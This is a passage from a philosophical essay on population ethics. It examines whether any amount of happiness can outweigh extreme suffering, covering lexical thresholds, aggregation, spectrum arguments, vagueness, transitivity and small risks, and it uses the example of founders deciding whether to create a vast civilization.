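The barely good lives could also include extreme suffering. A life with weeks of torture and just enough bliss to outweigh them can have the same total as an uneventful life with a little pleasure. The second civilization could therefore consist of 10^22 people who all go through torture, plus the trillion whose lives contain only torture. People who think that someone's own later happiness can make up for a terrible week will find the lives of the 10^22 less troubling than those of the trillion.

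One reply, which Mark Budolfson and Dean Spears made in 2018, is that every plausible axiology implies either the Very Repugnant Conclusion or a close relative of it, in which tiny benefits to an enormous existing population outweigh the addition of terrible lives. If so, repugnance cannot be a reason to prefer one theory to another. Under LTNU, though, tiny benefits cannot make up for tortured lives. The same is true of lexical total utilitarianism, provided that the benefits are trivial ones. LTNU instead implies that we should accept trillions of lives just above the threshold to avoid one below it. That may be as bad, but someone worried specifically about accepting torture for the sake of trivial pleasures can avoid that.

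A successionist can also reject the Very Repugnant Conclusion without rejecting the example civilization, as lexical total utilitarians do, because the civilization's good lives are all very good. The Very Repugnant Conclusion is a stronger objection to a successor that fills the universe with minds that use as little energy as possible while still being slightly happy. The total view would recommend such a successor if those minds produced the most welfare from the available energy.

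### Near-perfect paradise and small hell

Critics of negative utilitarianism have a matching objection, that minimizing total suffering can mean preferring a small hell to a near-perfect paradise where everyone has one slight pain. Gustafsson's case of bliss and pinpricks is one version. Magnus Vinding compares the two objections in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comparing repugnant conclusions*. He repeats that lexical views escape this one, then defends even the version of negative utilitarianism that does not.

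Vinding first asks what the slight pain is. A pinprick is a stimulus, and somebody in bliss might hardly notice it. If a person's pleasure drops from 100 units to 99 for a moment, nothing bad has happened on a view that counts only suffering. For the objection to apply, the moment has to be unpleasant overall, as in the sequence +100, +100, −1, +100. In that case, he says, the paradise contains an enormous number of real victims, though their suffering is mild.

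He then constructs a counterpart for classical utilitarians, called "Creating Hell to Please the Blissful". Everyone in a utopia always has the greatest possible pleasure, 100 units, except for one moment when they have 99. Nobody suffers. Classical utilitarianism implies that adding some lives in hell would be good if it raised everyone's pleasure to 100 for that moment and the utopia had enough inhabitants.

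Suppose the example civilization had no torture, but each of its 10^16 members had 1% less pleasure than usual for one hour of a seventy-year life. If a life's value depends only on its pleasure, restoring the missing 1% would be worth about 1.6 × 10^8 very good lives. If *d* is a million, that gain would justify creating around 160 tortured lives.

Vinding thinks this is far worse than the objection to his own side, because the small hell there at least replaces a larger total of misery, whereas the hell in his counterpart only makes happy people slightly happier. He still finds the small hell unacceptable. His comparison is convincing as far as it goes, since accepting 160 tortured lives for an hour of marginally better bliss is hard to defend. But both cases are persuasive mostly because each member of the large population has so little at stake. If the benefit were a whole splendid life,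 as in the example civilization, the hell would no longer look frivolous, although it might still be wrong. Someone could conclude from the two cases that the mistake is to let many trivial pains or pleasures count for more than torture.

### Letting only comparable harms add up

Partial aggregation is a position of this kind. Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, introduces it with two choices. In the first, you can save either one person from death or a larger number from paralysis. In the second, the larger group faces only mild headaches. Many people think that enough cases of paralysis would outweigh the death, but that no number of headaches would.

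Voorhoeve's *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014) defends a principle on which a person's claim to help is stronger the more they stand to gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. A claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. You then help the side whose relevant claims are stronger in total. A claim to avoid a dust speck is far too weak to count against a claim to avoid fifty years of torture, so you prevent the torture, even if 3^^^3 people would get dust specks as a result. The principle also fits Scanlon's judgement about the technician in agony during the football match.

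Whether partial aggregation favors creating the example civilization depends on whether possible people have claims to exist. If they do, a splendid life is probably a large enough benefit to count against a tortured one, and the trillion-to-one ratio favors going ahead. If they do not, the 10^16 have no claim to be created, while the 10,000 would have strong reason to complain. Voorhoeve's cases involve people who need help, so founders deciding whether to create anyone cannot simply apply his principle.

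Voorhoeve's principle is also about whom to help. The philosopher Larry Temkin applies a similar idea to which outcomes are better, where it causes a more serious problem. In Tomlin's examples, ten severe impairments outweigh one death and ten mild impairments outweigh one severe impairment, but mild impairments never count against death. A hundred mild impairments are then worse than ten severe ones, which are worse than one death, but the hundred mild ones are not worse than the death. This violates transitivity, which Temkin is prepared to consider giving up. As Tomlin notes, this structure is less troubling in a rule about whom to help, because what you ought to choose can depend on which options you have.

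Tomlin thinks partial aggregation faces a more serious problem when the people on each side have claims of different strengths. Suppose group A has one dying person and group B has ten people with severe impairments, so that you should help B. Then the same number of people with mild impairments join each group. On one reading of the rule, the mild claims in A count because they are weighed only against severe impairments, but the mild claims in B don't because they are weighed against a death. If there are enough mild claims, you should now help A, even though both groups gained the same claims. The other obvious reading compares every claim with the strongest one in the situation, and Tomlin argues that this also has unacceptable results.

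Joe Horton has raised a related difficulty about making several choices. In one form of it, which Hart describes in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, two groups that each lose to a rival group can win when they are combined and compared with both rivals together. Founders who approved a civilization one planet at a time might then reach a different verdict from founders who considered all the planets together. Hart denies that this is fatal. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, agrees there is a conflict but blames the principles about how separate choices should fit together, which he thinks we have independent reasons to doubt.

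### Putting a ceiling on trivial harms

Bounded aggregation, which avoids comparing claims with each other, holds that each kind of harm can make the world only so bad, however many people suffer it. In *My Current Solution to the Repugnant Conclusion*, Dagher (2025) supposes for illustration that pinpricks can never lower the world's value by more than 1 million in total, while a billion cases of horrific torture lower it by 1 billion. More pinpricks always make things worse, but no number of them is as bad as the torture. Dagher applies the same idea to lives barely worth living, whose combined value has an upper limit below that of a large enough population with excellent lives. A civilization of dull but slightly contented minds could then be unable to make up for its tortured members, however many of those minds it had.

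The view's implications for the example civilization depend on whether the total value of very good lives has a ceiling too. Suppose that ceiling is 10^9, the badness of torture has no ceiling, and *d* is a million. The 10,000 tortured lives then contribute −10^10, so the civilization is worse than an empty universe, and adding more happy members cannot change that. With a ceiling of 10^12, the civilization could still be well worth creating. We can't infer from the pinprick case which ceiling is right, or whether very good lives have one.

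Dagher admits that his view is strange, since somewhere between torture and pinpricks a slight reduction in pain must matter more than any increase in the number of people who feel it. According to *Comments on Torture vs. Dust Specks*, he gives a probability of about 40% to the additive view he rejects. Bentham's Bulldog thinks the ceiling is the bigger problem. If it applies to every kind of pain, torture has a ceiling as well, and each new case adds less than the one before. In a universe with enough torture already, torturing a great many people on Earth would be less bad than the first dust speck. Founders who held this view would need to know how much torture had occurred in distant galaxies to judge how bad it would be to add 10,000 tortured lives here.

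## Whether any threshold must be arbitrary

Dagher found it strange that, on his own view, there is a point at which a slight reduction in pain matters more than any number of sufferers. Every view with a threshold has this consequence, and critics say the spectrum argument shows that it is unacceptable. The argument moves from torture to a trivial pain in many small steps. At each step the pain is slightly milder but far more people suffer, which seems worse. If the argument works, enough trivial pain is worse than torture, and happiness that outweighs that pain could outweigh the torture too, as with the dust specks.

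Knutsson (2021), in *Many-valued logic and sequence arguments in value theory*, credits early versions of sequence arguments to Larry Temkin (1996), Alastair Norcross (1997) and Stuart Rachels (1998).

### From scalding water to a hot bath

Bentham's Bulldog reduces the argument to two premises:

- **Replacement:** if you make some suffering a tiny bit less intense but inflict it on 100,000 times as many people, things get worse.
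- **Transitivity**, which Mogensen's proof also uses: when every step in a chain makes things worse, the end of the chain is worse than the beginning.

Suppose that one person is in water at 200 degrees Fahrenheit, which is torture. A hundred people in water at 199.99 degrees would surely be worse, and 10,000 people at 199.98 degrees would be worse again. In this version, each step multiplies the victims by only 100. After *k* steps, there are 100^*k* people in water at 200 − 0.01*k* degrees. Cooling the water by 90 degrees takes 9,000 steps and ends with

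100^9,000 = 10^18,000

people in water at 110 degrees, an uncomfortably hot bath. By transitivity, their discomfort is worse than one person's torture. The number is finite, though no civilization will ever have that many members. The example civilization would have all 10^16 of its members in the water after eight steps, at 199.92 degrees. The argument therefore tests a principle, and founders would never have to choose between its two ends.

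Bentham's Bulldog uses duration to argue against a break in intensity, a point below which no number of pains is worse than one pain above it. Suppose we replace a ten-minute pain just above the break with 100,000 equally intense pains that each last one second less, then do the same to each of those. After 599 such steps, 10^2,995 people each have a one-second pain. We then replace each of those with a ten-minute pain of slightly lower intensity, just below the break. If every change makes things worse, enough pains below the break are worse than one above it. A defender of the break must say either that a pain can become imperceptibly milder and last 600 times as long without getting worse, or that one second less of pain can matter more than 100,000 times as many victims.

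People who call a threshold arbitrary may be objecting to the idea that one pain could be so bad that no number of slightly milder pains would be worse. Or they may be objecting that nobody can say where the threshold is, so any place we choose is a guess. Not knowing the location is the lesser problem, because we use many distinctions, such as the one between tall and short people, without knowing exactly where they fall.

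### A price that rises without limit

Bergman thinks the break looks less abrupt once we consider the suffering just below it. On his view, the happiness needed to compensate for suffering rises without limit as the suffering approaches the threshold. A threshold is then where a rising curve goes to infinity, instead of a sudden jump from a modest price to an infinite one. Bergman leaves the exact shape of the curve open, but a simple formula with this property is

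C(*i*) = 1/(*t* − *i*)

where *i* is the intensity of the suffering, *t* is the threshold, and C is the number of very good lives needed to compensate. With the threshold at 10, the prices are:

| Intensity | Very good lives needed |
|---|---|
| 9 | 1 |
| 9.9 | 10 |
| 9.99 | 100 |
| 9.999 | 1,000 |
| 10 | No number is enough |

The step from 9.999 to 10 is tiny, but a finite number of very good lives can make up for a pain at 9.999, and no number can make up for one at 10. With smaller steps, the number needed just below the threshold would be larger but still finite. Even for 10^18,000 pains at 9.999, 10^18,003 very good lives would be enough. They would not be enough for one pain at 10, so that one pain is worse than all the others together. Replacement therefore fails at this step, just as it would if the number of lives needed had stayed flat until the threshold and then jumped.

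Bergman also argues that the last step matters little in practice, because requiring more good than anyone could provide to offset suffering has much the same effect as requiring an infinite amount. This is true of the example civilization, where the verdict matches LTNU's if offsetting each tortured life takes more than about a trillion very good lives. But on the simple curve, the number required reaches a trillion only when the intensity is within a trillionth of a point of the threshold. On a steeper curve, such as *e*^(1/(*t* − *i*)), it reaches a trillion about 0.036 points below the threshold. So how well Bergman's practical point holds depends on how steep the real curve is.

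Measuring that would be difficult. Bruce Tsai pointed out to Bergman that people can tolerate water at 35°C for a very long time but find it hard to bear soon after it passes 40°C, because the nerve endings that detect painful heat start to fire at roughly that temperature. Suffering seems to shoot up when plotted against temperature, but it may rise quite steadily when plotted against nerve activity.

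### Vague boundaries

To many people, the spectrum argument at first resembles an old puzzle about vague words. In one version, 1,000 people stand in a row, each a millimetre shorter than the last, starting with somebody 2.5 metres tall. If a millimetre can never make the difference between being tall and not being tall, then the last person, at about 1.5 metres, is tall too. Philosophers call this a sorites argument, and nearly everyone agrees that it fails because "tall" is vague.

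Defenders of spectrum arguments usually reply that theirs have a different logical form. In *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, Thomas (2021) answers with a spectrum argument that clearly fails because of vagueness. In this argument, one pleasure "outdoes" another if it is ecstatic for at least as long and has a greater total intensity over time. It seems that if we make an ecstatic pleasure very slightly weaker and twice as long, the new pleasure outdoes the old one. After enough steps, a barely noticeable pleasure would outdo an ecstatic one, which is impossible because the barely noticeable pleasure is never ecstatic. The chain must fail where pleasures stop being ecstatic, and "ecstatic" is vague. If the badness of suffering depends on something similarly vague, such as whether it is unbearable, the hot-water argument could fail in the same way.

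What this achieves depends on how vagueness works. On one popular theory, supervaluationism, a statement is true only if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise. Every acceptable way of making "unbearable" precise puts a break somewhere in the sequence, so it is true that there is a break. But they put it in different places, so no claim that the break is at a particular step, such as the one from 163.20 to 163.19 degrees, is true. A defender of LTNU who accepts this theory has a good answer to the complaint about location, because there is no hidden fact for them to find.

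Defenders who say the threshold's location is indeterminate have still conceded that a break exists. The philosophers Toby Handfield and Wlodek Rabinowicz find this hard to believe even if the location is indeterminate, as Thornley (2023) reports in *Papers in Population Ethics*. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that it could ever be vague whether something is infinitely bad. That seems too quick, since a defender can reply that if it is vague whether someone's suffering is unbearable, it is also vague whether that suffering is infinitely bad. But this reply is awkward for a civilization's founders, because if its worst-off members were borderline cases, it would be neither true nor false that the civilization was worse than an empty universe.

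### Degrees of truth

Knutsson considers many-valued logic, in which a statement can have a degree of truth between 0 and 1. Losing one more hair, for example, can make it slightly truer that somebody is bald. Knutsson finds it plausible that torture is worse than any amount of mild discomfort. Someone who agrees could say that the replacement claim is almost, but not completely, true at every step.

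Whether that is enough depends on how transitivity works for partial truths. Suppose that for each of the 9,000 hot-water steps, the claim that it makes things worse is true to degree 0.9999. Under a strong form of transitivity, the conclusion of a chain is at least as true as its least true link, so it would be true to at least degree 0.9999 that the hot baths are worse than torture. Under a weaker form, the shortfalls add up. Over 9,000 steps they come to 0.9, so the steps guarantee the conclusion only to degree 0.1.

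Knutsson tests ten forms of transitivity and finds that the spectrum argument is valid under several strong forms but not under weaker ones. He tentatively finds almost all of these strong forms intuitively problematic, though a few moderately strong ones might be acceptable. Even then, people who believe in a threshold could partly avoid the argument's conclusion by making a weaker claim about torture. He leaves open what it would mean for one outcome to be worse than another to degree one third, so it is hard to judge which form is right.

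*Lexicality between mild discomfort and unbearable suffering* (Vinding, 2022) applies the idea directly to the threshold. Vinding imagines a hundred steps from one state of suffering to a much milder one. At each step, it is true only to degree 0.01 that the worse state is worse than any amount of the milder one next to it. If these degrees add up, it is completely true that the first state is worse than any amount of the last. This answers the complaint that a break exists better than supervaluationism does, because no single step takes the claim from wholly false to wholly true. However, Vinding offers the addition as a toy model. It also leaves founders without a decision. If the worst lives in their civilization were fifty steps up from the mild end, it might be half true that nothing could make up for them, and the founders would still have to choose whether to go ahead.

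### Several thresholds, or none that is abrupt

A defender can instead accept breaks and try to make them less surprising. Vinding describes a view from the philosopher Justin Klocksiem, who puts an absolute threshold between discomfort and "genuine pain", and suggests that there could be another between genuine pain and unbearable suffering. Intensity would still rise gradually on both sides of each threshold. To illustrate, Vinding supposes that discomfort involves one brain circuit and genuine pain also involves a second. The first activity in the second circuit, however slight, is then a step from nothing to something.

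This gives the break a cause, but it also oddly implies that the slightest activity in the second circuit would be worse than any amount of activity in the first, even if the person could hardly feel the difference. Adding more thresholds does not remove this problem, since replacement fails at each one.

Vinding (2020), in *Lexical views without abrupt breaks*, uses a result by Gustaf Arrhenius and Rabinowicz to argue that a lexical view needs no such step. Suppose that three seconds of torment are worse than any number of stubbed toes, but one second is not. Consider this sequence:

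1. One stubbed toe
2. One second of torment
3. Two seconds of torment
4. Three seconds of torment

A sequence of harms might start with a stubbed toe and continue with one, two and three seconds of torment. Enough stubbed toes are worse than one second of torment. Three separate seconds are worse than a two-second episode, which is only as bad as two separate seconds. A pair of two-second episodes totals four seconds, which is worse than three. So enough of each harm is worse than the next one in the sequence, but no number of stubbed toes is worse than three seconds of torment.

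The result is correct, but anyone who uses it has to give up separability, the principle that unaffected people make no difference to which outcome is better. Thornley explains why, using the same kind of repetition Mogensen used to get from three tortured lives to one. If 1,000 stubbed toes are worse than one second of torment, separability and transitivity imply that 3,000 are worse than three seconds, which contradicts the claim that no number of stubbed toes is worse than three seconds of torment.

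Vinding mentions a variant on which the three seconds must be consecutive and happen to the same person. One second each for three people then no longer counts as the special case, which removes the contradiction. But suppose that 1,000 stubbed toes are worse than one person's two seconds of torment. If a million people with two seconds each were worse than one person with three, then a billion stubbed toes would also be worse than the three seconds, which the view denies. The variant therefore still has a sharp break between two seconds and three, since no number of people with two seconds of torment could be worse than one person with three.

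The sequence can work if we give up separability, for example by limiting the total badness of stubbed toes to that of two and a half seconds of torment. As with Dagher's ceiling, the drawback is that how much a stubbed toe matters then depends on how many there are elsewhere. Vinding replies that each additional stubbed toe could add the same amount of badness when we compare stubbed toes only with each other, but less and less when we compare them with more intense suffering. That is consistent, but founders choosing between torture for a few and stubbed toes for many would have to use the second measure, on which the number of distant stubbed toes still matters.

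### Pains that cannot be compared

Giving up completeness, one way to resist Mogensen's proof, also offers a reply to the spectrum argument. At some steps, the outcome with 100 people in slightly cooler water might be incomparable with the outcome with one person in the hotter water. Replacement would then be false at those steps, but so would the claim that seemed hard to believe, that one person's suffering is worse than any number of nearly identical cases.

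Derek Parfit defended a view of this kind about good lives, on which differences in quality make comparisons imprecise. Fanciullo, in *Imprecise Lexical Superiority and the (Slightly Less) Repugnant Conclusion*, points out that this view does not help when only duration changes, because twenty seconds of a pain seems precisely twice as bad as ten. Parfit's view therefore implies that enough lives containing a single minute of ecstasy are better than many long and wonderful ones. Likewise, enough one-second agonies would be worse than a ten-minute agony of the same intensity.

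This restores only half of the duration version of the spectrum argument. The other half replaces each one-second pain with a longer but milder one, and a defender can still appeal to imprecision there. Fanciullo also allows that a pain may become worse after ten minutes in a way that isn't just the sum of its seconds. That would be a difference in quality, so a defender could call this comparison imprecise too.

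Handfield and Rabinowicz raise a more general difficulty. In ordinary cases, a large enough improvement settles a comparison. Thornley gives the example of two job contracts with equal pay, one for 40 hours a week and the other for 39 hours and 59 minutes. The 40-hour job is worse. If it paid somewhat more, the two might be hard to compare, but with a large enough raise it would clearly be better. The hot-water case would have to be different. One person in slightly cooler water is better than one person in the hotter water. As we add people to the cooler water, the two outcomes become incomparable, and they must then stay incomparable even if we add 10^18,000 more. Thornley calls this radical incommensurability and notes that other examples of incomparable options have nothing like it. Anyone who uses incomparability to avoid a strange break must explain why adding people stops making a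 difference in this case alone.

### Giving up transitivity

Temkin and Rachels respond to spectrum arguments by doubting that "worse than" is transitive. They can accept that every step makes things worse and still deny that the hot baths are worse than the torture.

The result is a cycle. The sequence run backward starts with 10^18,000 people in hot baths, and each step leaves one hundredth as many people in water 0.01 degrees hotter. After 9,000 steps, one person is left in scalding water. If replacement is true, each step is an improvement. Going from the one person in scalding water back to the hot baths is another improvement, because torture is worse than any amount of discomfort.

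Bentham's Bulldog argues that nobody should accept such cycles. Someone who will pay a penny for each improvement can be led around this one indefinitely, losing $90.01 each time. People can avoid the loss by letting their choices depend on past trades or the trades available later, but it is hard to see why either should affect whether one outcome is better than another.

Cycles also conflict with a simple principle about combining things. Suppose that planet A is better than planet B, B is better than C, and C is better than A, and that none of them affects the others. Having A and B looks better than having B and C, because A is better than B and B is better than C. But both pairs include B, and C is better than A, so having B and C also looks better than having A and B.

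Even someone who accepts all this still faces sharp breaks, a point Bentham's Bulldog credits to the philosopher Theron Pummer. In the hot-water case, we can compare each temperature directly with the torture of one person at 200 degrees, without chaining any steps together. Enough people at 199.99 degrees would be worse than the one, but no number at 110 degrees would be. Somewhere in between, there must be a temperature at which enough people would be worse than the one, while no number would be at 0.01 degrees less. Rejecting transitivity lets us accept replacement between neighbouring temperatures, but the comparison with torture still depends on a tiny difference.

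### When suffering becomes unbearable

The threshold would seem less arbitrary if something important changed at that point. *Clarifying lexical thresholds* (Vinding, 2020) discusses one proposal, in which suffering crosses the threshold when it is so intense that the sufferer cannot consent to it. Under this proposal, a single instance of such unbearable suffering is worse than any amount of bearable suffering.

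Vinding objects that spectrum arguments often measure the wrong thing, such as temperature, instead of how bad the experience is. His example, adapted from Tomasik, starts with somebody burning at 500°C for a day, then at 490°C for ten days, then at 480°C for a hundred, and so on until the temperature is 50°C and the burning lasts 10^45 days. But touching a 200-degree object for a split second may cause no suffering, while prolonged contact with a 100-degree rod is agony. And a person who endured 50°C for long enough would eventually feel much worse than uncomfortably hot, so the end of the sequence might contain unbearable suffering too.

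That last point does not apply to Bentham's Bulldog's version, which spreads the milder pain across different people. The complaint about temperature applies to both versions, but we can avoid it by describing the steps as small reductions in how intense the pain feels. Believers in a threshold then have to say that a slight difference in felt intensity can separate bearable from unbearable suffering.

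Lexical views of good lives rely on a similar claim. Thornley explains that their defenders can say a life stops being meaningful or autonomous at some point in a sequence of ever poorer lives. On this view, two lives with nearly identical details could differ greatly in value. Thornley replies that this hides the problem, because those details might differ only by a single second of pain.

Thornley is right that a difference in kind does not remove the break, but it does help with the charge of arbitrariness. The threshold is then the point where a particular person can no longer endure what is happening, not a temperature that somebody picked, and people who are equally hot may be on different sides of it. Vinding accepts that being unbearable comes in degrees, but adds that we can still distinguish completely unbearable suffering from suffering that is easy to bear.

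A threshold at what people can bear has its own problem. Two people might feel equally intense pain, but one can bear it because she knows help is coming, while the other cannot because he has no hope. On this view, his suffering is worse than any number of cases like hers. Many people would agree that his situation is worse, since despair is itself a form of suffering, but they may not agree that it is worse than a trillion cases like hers.

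### Very brief agony

It is also unclear how long extreme suffering must last to count. Bergman originally wanted to say that no happiness could make up for even an instant of it, but lost confidence in that claim. If there is no minimum duration, one microsecond of agony would make a civilization of 10^16 otherwise perfect lives worse than an empty universe.

But setting a minimum brings back the duration version of the spectrum argument. If the minimum is one hour, one person's hour of agony is worse than any number of agonies one second shorter. Tsai found it odd to prevent one person's hour-long cluster headache, one of the most painful conditions known, instead of a million people's five-minute ones, which add up to about nine and a half years of pain. Suppose again that one in every million members of the example civilization suffers one hour of agony. All 10 billion of these people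 cross the threshold if the minimum is 60 minutes, but none do if it is 61.

Bergman notes that a nanosecond of touching a hot frying pan probably doesn't feel like a nanosecond taken from the middle of an hour of touching it. So what we imagine as extremely brief agony may not be agony. This makes the microsecond case less troubling, but it has little bearing on agony that lasts seconds or minutes.

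The idea of unbearable suffering may offer a better way to set a minimum duration. Vinding observes that pain of constant intensity can be endurable at first and become unbearable later. The minimum would then be however long the sufferer could endure the pain, so nobody would have to choose a number of minutes. In a successor civilization, that time would also have to be measured as the sufferer experienced it. For a digital mind running a million times faster than a human one, a second on the clock could contain more than eleven days of pain.

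### The rivals have a break too

Most people who reject a threshold at extreme suffering accept one elsewhere. Vinding points out that if only pleasure and pain matter, a single slightly unpleasant experience is worse than any number of neutral ones, because neutral experiences never add up to anything bad.

Thornley develops a similar point about whole lives into a dilemma for both sides. It assumes that we can get from any life to any other through a finite number of slight changes, such as one more second of pain. Anyone who ranks awful lives as worse than any number of mildly bad ones must then either accept a sharp break or appeal to radical incommensurability. If there is a sharp break, then somewhere between the awful and the mildly bad lives, any number of lives is worse than any number of otherwise identical lives with one extra second of pleasure. Under radical incommensurability,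 no number of the slightly better lives is worse than even one of the slightly worse ones.

On the total view and its relatives, enough good lives can be better than any population. Thornley asks defenders of these views to consider a long, turbulent life whose joys only just outweigh its miseries. If we keep adding seconds of pain, one at a time, the life eventually stops being worth living. If all lives are comparable, one particular second makes the difference. Any number of lives without that second is better than any number of lives with it, because only the lives without it are good. Thornley finds this about as implausible as the corresponding break in lexical views.

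Defenders of these views can avoid it by saying that some lives are neither good nor bad nor exactly neutral, and that adding them to a population makes it incomparable with what it was before. But with some further assumptions about how such lives compare with others, Thornley proves that enough of them would be no worse than any heaven, however good, and no better than any hell, however terrible. Thornley concludes that the dilemma for lexical views gives us little reason to prefer their rivals.

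This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks it absurd for a ranking of populations to depend on a single second in a life. But much less depends on one life at the zero line than at a lexical threshold. On the total view, the extra second might move the turbulent life from slightly above zero to slightly below it, a small loss that a single very good life could outweigh many times over. Under LTNU, an extra second that takes a life past the threshold makes that life outweigh 10^16 very good ones. The founders of the example civilization could misjudge the zero line by one second of pain without changing their verdict, but if they had misjudged the threshold by enough that none of the 10,000 tortured lives actually crossed it, a civilization they had considered worse than nothing would turn out to be enormously good.

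## How a threshold deals with small risks of extreme suffering

Founders could not know in advance how many members, if any, would cross the threshold, and they could be wrong about whether the worst-off had crossed it. If nothing can outweigh torture, it seems that nothing can outweigh any chance of it, however small. The philosopher William MacAskill raised this problem in an online reply to Vinding, who had criticized his book *What We Owe the Future*. Suppose you can either guarantee a trillion lives of bliss or remove a one-in-10^36 chance that somebody will have a life of suffering. A lexical view seems to imply that you should remove the chance, which MacAskill thinks is wrong.

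Vinding answered that the example mixes a question about value with a separate puzzle about tiny probabilities. He still thinks that preventing a lifetime of extreme torture for certain is better than creating 10^48 blissful lives. Separating the two questions is reasonable, but founders have to decide under uncertainty, so they also need an answer to the puzzle.

### Any risk, some risks or only certainties

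Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that believers in lexical priority have no good answer. Suppose an act would bring enormous benefits but might also cause torture. They can say one of three things:

- any chance of torture rules the act out;
- only the certainty of torture rules it out;
- a chance above some limit, such as 5%, rules it out.

Forbidding any chance of extreme suffering would leave people with nothing they could do, because almost every act carries some chance of causing it. If the view forbade only acts that were certain to cause extreme suffering, it would be useless, because hardly anything is certain. Founders could even approve the example civilization, because there is one chance in 10^4343 that nobody in it will have a tortured life.

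Risks that each fall below a limit can together exceed it. In *Here, I refute lexical priority theories in ethics*, Huemer imagines a rule against punishing anyone who has more than a 5% chance of being innocent. If two defendants each have a 4% chance of being innocent, a court may punish either one. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 7.84%, so punishing both seems to break the rule. Similarly, suppose founders accept at most a 1% chance of a tortured life, and plan 1,000 settlements that each have a 0.5% chance of containing one. Each settlement is within the limit, but the chance of at least one tortured life across all of them is over 99%.

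If the founders count the risks they have already taken, the threshold could allow them to build two settlements but not an identical third. If other people's risks count too, strangers in another galaxy could take enough risks to bar the founders from building any. But if each person's risks are counted separately, the founders could get around the limit by putting a different person in charge of each settlement. Huemer makes the same objection about juries, whose standard of proof would depend on how many people they, or other juries, had already convicted.

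Another proposal limits the risk to each individual instead of the risk that anyone will suffer. The example civilization does very well by this standard, since each member's risk is one in a trillion. But suppose the limit is 10%. One act has a 10.1% chance of leading to the torture of one person. Another act tortures everyone in one of ten groups of a million people, chosen at random. Nobody's risk from the second act exceeds 10%, so the rule allows the second act but not the first, even though the second is certain to torture a million people.

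Huemer would drop lexical priority and give torture a very large but finite weight. A risk then counts in proportion to its probability. If one tortured life cancels a million very good ones, a one-in-a-trillion risk of torture reduces the expected value of each life in the example civilization by only a millionth of a very good life's value.

### Stubbed toes in many galaxies

Bentham's Bulldog uses Huemer's idea to argue that enough trivial pains are worse than torture. You can either prevent everyone on Earth from painfully stubbing a toe, or have a one-in-Rayo's-number chance of preventing one person's torture. Rayo's number is so large that even 3^^^3 is negligible beside it. The argument then runs as follows:

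1. Sparing everyone the stubbed toes is better than such a tiny chance of preventing torture.
2. What happens in distant galaxies that neither option affects makes no difference to which is better.
3. So if Rayo's number of galaxies each face the same choice, it is better to prevent the stubbed toes in all of them.
4. But taking the chance in every galaxy would prevent one case of torture on average.
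5. So preventing some vast number of stubbed toes is better than preventing about one case of torture.

An average of one success still leaves about a 37% chance that no galaxy's attempt succeeds. The same reasoning applies with ten times as many galaxies, when the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is above 99.99%.

One reader objected that this argument is about how to make decisions and shows nothing about value. *Comments on Torture vs. Dust Specks* replies that the argument compares how good two lotteries are, which doesn't require anyone to make a decision. The argument assumes only that unconnected lotteries elsewhere don't affect the comparison. This assumption is separability applied to risks, so people who have already given up separability can reject the second step.

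People who believe in a threshold and keep separability have to reject the first step, and some do so willingly. Elif, a commenter on the original post, divides pain into five levels and would rather prevent a 10^−100 chance of one second at the highest level than the certainty of 10^100 years at the level below, provided those years consist of separate, independent episodes.

### A risk that everyone would take

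Thornley suggested a related argument based on what is good for each person. Suppose an enormous number of people can either each get a dust speck in the eye or enter a lottery that picks one of them at random to be tortured. If there are enough people, each person's risk of torture is so small that the lottery seems better for them than the certain speck. If the lottery is better for everyone, it seems better overall. But the lottery is certain to have a victim, and it shouldn't matter who the victim is, so one person's torture is better than that many specks.

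Dagher denies that the lottery is better for each person. He would rather have a speck, or even something slightly worse, than any chance of torture. Another commenter asks people who share this preference to imagine a risk 10^100 times smaller than the chance that a stranger will enter their house and torture them in the next few minutes. Their total risk of torture was never zero and would hardly change, which makes it harder to insist on taking the speck.

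Another objection, from a reader called Skeptasmic, is that almost anyone would accept a speck to save someone else from torture. That may be true, but the argument is about what is good for each person, and generous people often choose what is worse for themselves.

The same reasoning favors the example civilization. Each member is almost certain to have a very good life, with a one-in-a-trillion risk of a tortured one. People routinely take much larger risks of agony. A commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's post estimates that people in rich countries have about a one-in-12-million chance each year of dying on the road after more than a minute of excruciating pain. The commenter is guessing that one road death in a thousand is like that, and a minute of agony involves far less suffering than a tortured life. But the civilization's risk is more than 80,000 times smaller, and few people would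 stop driving to avoid a risk that small.

The weak point is the step from what is better for each member to what is better overall. Everyone has the same good prospects before the lottery, but afterwards 10,000 members have tortured lives, and their earlier prospects are no comfort to them. The founders also can't ask the members before the civilization exists, so they would be accepting the risk on the members' behalf.

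### Giving up continuity

Expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk, ranks gambles by the average value of their possible results, weighted by probability. Lexical views can keep three of the four axioms in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem: completeness, transitivity and independence (mixing the same chance of the same thing into two gambles never changes which is better). They must give up the fourth, continuity.

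Suppose a gamble leads to a paradise of 10^16 very good lives with probability *p*, and otherwise to a single tortured life with nobody else. Continuity requires some *p*, strictly between 0 and 1, that makes the gamble exactly as good as an empty universe. On the total view, if a tortured life cancels out a million very good ones, that *p* is about one in ten billion. On a lexical view, no such *p* exists, because the gamble is worse than the empty universe at every probability below 1 and better at 1.

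So the total view also has the uncomfortable implication that we should accept almost certain torture for one person in return for slightly more than a one-in-ten-billion chance of paradise.

Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, explains how to evaluate gambles if we drop continuity and keep the other axioms. We take the probability-weighted average of each number in the dictionary-order model separately, then compare the averages in the same order. Founders who used this method would choose the plan with the lowest expected number of tortured lives, and would consider happiness only to break ties.

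Using separate numbers is better than calling torture infinitely bad. Suppose a patient will die without treatment, and three drugs could cure him but have a 20%, a 1% and a one-in-100-million chance of killing him. If death is infinitely bad, any chance of it is infinitely bad too, so the three drugs look equally bad. With separate numbers, the doctor should choose the safest drug. The method also answers part of Huemer's complaint that a lexical view would forbid everything, because the option with the least risk is still best when every option has some.

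Bergman can say that his view is consistent because giving up continuity breaks none of the other axioms, so it does not create cycles like the one with the hot baths. But the view can still be hard to believe, because exact ties in risk are rare and happiness would almost never affect a choice. *Comments on Torture vs. Dust Specks* points out that, on such a view, you shouldn't scratch an itchy nose if that raised your risk of torture by even one in a googolplex, which is 1 followed by 10^100 zeros. One reader replied that equally small chances of great joy would balance such risks. That could help Dagher, whose view may allow enough joy to outweigh torture, but under LTNU no chance of joy can balance a chance of torture.

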